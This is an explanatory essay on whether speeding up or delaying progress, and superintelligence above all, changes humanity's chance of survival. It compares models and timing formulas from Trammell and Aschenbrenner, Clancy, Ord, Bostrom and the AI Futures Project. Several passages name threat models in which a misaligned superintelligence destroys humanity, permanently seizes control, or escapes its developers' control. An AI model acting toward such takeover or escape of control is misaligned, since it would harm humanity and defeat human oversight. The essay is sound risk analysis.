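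2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, goes too far in taking the paper to mean that slowing down usually makes civilisation less likely to survive. If the safest growth rate is above zero, that is a reason not to stop growing for ever, but it doesn't show whether the world is now growing too slowly or too fast. The post itself quotes a passage from the paper saying that growth can be too fast if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

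All the results about wealth assume that governments choose the best policy, at least by the standards of people who discount the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse these results, and that faster technology could too if safety policy doesn't improve to match.

### Will the danger pass?

Acceleration can raise the chance of survival only if the hazard rate is falling towards zero, or if faster growth would make it do so. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain eventually, whatever the pace of progress. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a *time of perils*, a short dangerous period followed by a much safer future. Harris (2023) sets out Thorstad's reasons in *Summary*.

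Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but he isn't persuaded. He was responding to an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption drives the risk, and he objected that the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology. Technology drives the risk in the 2024 version, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his criticism. Thorstad's two other objections are harder to answer. More work on safety may not be enough to control the risks, and real societies may not do what is optimal. The newer model assumes that neither problem arises.

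He rejects two other arguments. Humanity might grow wiser, but he doubts governments will become much more patient than their voters. People might spread to other planets, but that would be little protection against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

Some readers of Harris's summary thought that Thorstad had left out the main argument. One said that most people who believe in a time of perils do so because they expect advanced AI to end it, a possibility that Thorstad mentions in a footnote and sets aside. Wei Dai argued that once civilisation has developed nearly every technology it can, new inventions will no longer surprise it, and it can build defences against all the known threats. A third reader called it wishful thinking to expect AI to cut every risk almost to zero permanently. Wei Dai's argument at least gives a reason for the hazard to fall that doesn't depend on rich societies choosing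 to spend more on safety, although civilisation would first have to survive the inventions made along the way.

If Thorstad is right, acceleration may make no difference to whether humanity eventually destroys itself, but when this happens still matters. Suppose the risk stays at 20% a century forever and all of it is state risk. An advance is then valuable if life keeps improving, worthless if life stays the same, and harmful if life gets worse. If the risk keeps rising, an advance can be harmful even though life is improving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a similar case, in which a society could last a very long time at a low and fairly safe level of technology, and acceleration shortens its life expectancy.

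### Putting numbers on faster science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) tests the worry on one real danger. Science may soon allow terrorists to design viruses far deadlier than natural ones. Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares forecasts of this harm with how much science has historically improved people's health and incomes.

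In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If the new dangers can't end civilisation, faster science is worth having as long as they kill less than about 0.15% of people a year. The best forecasts he could find put the death rate well below that.

These forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people debated the risks to humanity. Half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were experts in the relevant subjects. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. The median expert gave about 10%. The two groups disagreed much more about extinction. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the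 superforecasters' forecasts do.

The conclusion therefore depends mainly on how likely extinction is. In one version of Clancy's model, using the experts' estimates, the risks of accelerating science outweigh the benefits if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. That threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' estimates. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, though nobody can yet check either group's long-range forecasts.

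In this model a more valuable future counts against acceleration, while under state risk it counted in favour. The two results are compatible because in Clancy's main calculation, faster science brings forward the start of the dangerous period but not its end, so humanity spends an extra year in danger. If science eventually brings the danger under control, a possibility Clancy also considers, faster science could shorten the dangerous period, and a more valuable future would then strengthen the case for acceleration.

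## What follows when some fields advance faster than others, as with AI?

One forum reader objected that nobody can move all of civilisation forward together, and that people instead have many small ways to advance individual parts of it. The reader argued that any effort to advance everything would leave some fields behind, and feared that these would be the wrong ones.

Ord uses the term *differential progress* for advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. It includes Bostrom's older idea of speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. Ord thinks differential progress could greatly change the shape or length of the future. But if advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse.

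Suppose that advancing every field by a year is worth −1, and advancing only the safer fields is worth +3. If the safer fields are going to advance anyway, advancing the rest as well lowers the total from +3 to −1, a loss of 4, however the fields interact. Advancing the rest alone would also be worth −4 if the effects of the parts add up, but they may not. Early vaccine research, for instance, is worth more if engineered viruses also arrive early.

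Ord suspects that the remaining, harmful kinds of progress might include much of what advocates of progress want. Nuclear weapons, climate change and large-scale resource depletion became possible only through scientific, technological and economic progress. His argument may therefore favour advancing moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying the other kinds.

### Can anyone separate the parts?

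Another reader doubted that anyone can speed up one kind of progress alone, because the kinds reinforce each other. Growth, peace and egalitarian values encourage democracy, which in turn encourages more of all three. If the kinds are inseparable, differential progress is impossible and people can only advance them all together. The value of doing that still depends on how humanity ends, so inseparability doesn't show that advancing progress is good. The kinds also seem only loosely linked in the cases that matter most, since the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without becoming a democracy.

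A different objection extends the economist Friedrich Hayek's criticism of central planning. If planners know too little to run an economy, they may know even less about where research will lead. One reader reported that people who argue this way accept only a few exceptions, such as banning some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, however, think people can often speed up or delay particular technologies, and that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research. The planning objection is strongest for basic research, where nobody can foresee the uses, and weaker for dangers people can already identify.

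The same reader set out an argument that humanity can't safely stop advancing. Without further advances, the argument goes, institutions decay or populations shrink, and society declines within decades or centuries. A declining society is more vulnerable to supervolcanoes and to its own wars, so humanity has to keep advancing until it can stay safe without further progress. The reader wasn't convinced overall, and noted that the argument shows only that progress is better than no progress, which leaves differential progress open as an option. Ord writes of steady growth that such an argument can at most show that people need progress to avoid collapse, even if progress shortens their future.

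### When technology outruns safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a short example to show why their support for acceleration doesn't extend to uneven progress. The hazard rate in the example is A × *x*. A is the level of technology, and a higher level is always more dangerous. The other factor, *x*, stands for policies and tools that make people safer over time, and it follows its own schedule whatever happens to technology. At time *t*,

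A = (1 + *t*)^*k* and *x* = (1 + *t*)^−2

so the hazard rate is (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2). The total hazard is finite if *k* is below 1 and infinite otherwise. If *k* is 0.5, for example, the total is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. If faster technological growth raises *k* to 1.5, the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

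This result holds only if technology grows faster permanently. A one-off lead does less damage. We can work out how much by measuring time in centuries, so that the hazard starts at about 1% a year, and keeping *k* at 0.5.

| What moves ahead by a century | Total hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 14% |
| Technology only | 2.30 | 10% |
| Safety only | 1.29 | 28% |
| Both | 1.41 | 24% |

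Advancing both safety and technology makes survival more likely, because humanity skips its most dangerous century. But all of the improvement comes from safety, and survival would be even more likely if safety advanced while technology stayed where it was. So even if progress as a whole makes humanity safer, some parts of it may not.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, by contrast, safety policy tightens as technology advances. The effect of speeding up one field therefore depends heavily on whether safety responds to technology or develops independently of it.

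### Three ways AI could matter

Ord doesn't discuss AI in his essay, so applying his argument to it takes some inference. The answer depends on how AI affects the rest of progress and humanity's other risks.

If AI moved law, ethics and safety research ahead as far as it moved technology, the result would be an advancement in Ord's sense. Hastening AI would then be good or bad for the same reasons as hastening progress in general.

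AI's effects so far look uneven. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in July, Ord says that recent leaps have mostly come in tasks like maths and coding, where developers can check an AI's answers automatically and train it on the results. Other skills may need experience that takes time to gain, because no number of AI copies can learn from events that haven't happened yet. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this kind of unevenness "asymmetric acceleration" and warn that AI could bring change faster than human institutions can handle. That would put AI closer to the "technology only" row of the table than to the "both" row.

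**AI is itself the dangerous step.** *Superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might destroy humanity or permanently take control from it. If the risk is the same no matter when people build it, this is a transition risk, and the earlier break-even rule applies. With an 80% chance of survival, delaying superintelligence is a loss if final years are more than 1.25 times as good as present ones.

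This result changes if an extra year of safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous, because the delay then raises the chance that humanity has a future at all. On Ord's million-year comparison, improving that chance by about one part in a million would make up for delaying all progress by a year.

In the interview, Ord worries that if AI speeds up AI research, it may help capabilities more than safety or governance, so people would be less prepared when they reached any given level of capability. Society might also miss early warnings. People learned to regulate cars and guns by seeing them cause manageable harms, but if five years of AI progress happened in one year, AI could skip the stage at which its harms are still manageable.

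Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence rather than a pause. "Pause" suggests that development will resume automatically, whereas a moratorium would last until society found a compelling case for lifting it. One of his reasons for wanting to halt development is that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. He doesn't derive his support for a moratorium from the value of an advancement.

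A well-behaved superintelligence could help people prevent wars and stop engineered pandemics, so delaying it would leave humanity exposed to those dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and to increase it otherwise.

That is a useful rough guide, but the size of the risk matters less than how quickly waiting reduces it. Suppose building superintelligence now would carry a 20% risk, a year of safety work would cut this to 18%, and other dangers add a 0.1% risk each year. Waiting a year would raise the chance of surviving superintelligence from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, which outweighs the added 0.1% risk from other dangers. If the safety work achieved nothing and humanity was going to build superintelligence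 anyway, waiting would only add risk, even if the risk from AI were 90%.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives much more weight to what superintelligence could cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will eventually die too unless medicine changes radically.

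Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

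(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety work keeps reducing the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which the risk of catastrophe declines. His formula implies that people now alive should launch when the risk has fallen to

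(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this comes to about 19%. People would wait about nine years if the risk started at 50%, and about eight months if it started at 20%. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is either very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects it to improve fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to study directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is differential progress within AI development, because it speeds up one phase and delays the next.

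Bostrom's model counts only people now alive, which explains much of the contrast with Ord. In Bostrom's model, nothing makes up for the death of someone who dies during a delay. On Ord's curve, later generations replace the people who die, and value continues. The long-term risk of a delay is that humanity dies out, and the yearly chance of that is much lower than a person's yearly chance of dying.

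Bostrom's formula shows how much this matters. If we replace the 2.5% yearly death rate with a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe, and assume that humanity is almost completely safe after a successful launch, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to just under 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait grows from about nine years to about 38. Bostrom doesn't make this calculation, and he leaves the perspective that includes future generations for later work.

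### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it especially strange that Bostrom considers only existing people, because Bostrom's earlier work on the far future helped to found longtermism. He calls the stated limits a "deniability clause". He argues that readers may conclude that racing ahead is wise, while Bostrom can tell critics that he only worked out what one perspective implies.

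Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He has also told critics that he wouldn't defend the perspective as correct, only as one part of a more plausible overall view. These caveats are a fair defence of the calculation, but the considerations he left out could reverse its conclusion, so it doesn't settle what governments should do.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and largely ignores their preferences. Someone alive today may care about future generations and refuse to gamble everyone's life on a chance of living for 1,000 years. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, and suggests that older people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out younger people's wish to save their grandparents. But this comparison includes only people who are already alive, and a preference for humanity to continue would not cancel out in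 the same way.

Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he considers somewhat excessive, but he would ask for a solid majority of the world's population. Ord similarly says it would be extraordinarily hard to justify building superintelligence if less than half of humanity thought it desirable.

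### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The most detailed recent proposal for delay is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI companies make their research public, dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders, and the companies increase their systems' capabilities slowly. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They recommend the plan but do not predict that governments will adopt it.

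The AI Futures Project wants a delay mainly so that society can prepare. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, said in Axios' *First look* that a delay would give society more time to solve the problems superintelligence raises. The group thinks that companies have no adequate plan for controlling such systems. Even if companies could control them, a few people could end up with the world's only superintelligences and be able to use them to take over. Safety research alone wouldn't solve that problem, which is one reason the plan spreads the technology among many companies and countries.

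The plan delays superintelligence but lets much other progress continue. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told the news site Semafor. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the plan, note that it would still involve extremely fast economic growth. Ord's comparison suggests that the delay would sacrifice little. Delaying all progress by ten years in a million-year future would be worthwhile if it made survival more likely by about one part in 100,000, and delaying only superintelligence should sacrifice less than that.

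People now alive would lose much more from a ten-year delay. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die in that time, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. In Bostrom's simple timing model, a ten-year wait is best for existing people if the risk starts at about 53% and falls by a tenth each year. Advanced AI short of superintelligence might improve medicine in the meantime, and Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer wait.

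Ord is more worried about how a pause would work in practice. Military projects might continue under an exemption, or developers might move to less cooperative countries. Computing power could accumulate during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended, and a strict global ban might never end. Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire, with many developers waiting just below the limit, ready to race once it lifts. But he thinks a long moratorium could become easier to maintain as people came to see it as normal and investors stopped betting on superintelligence. If chips were accumulating, governments could also restrict the few companies that make chipmaking equipment.
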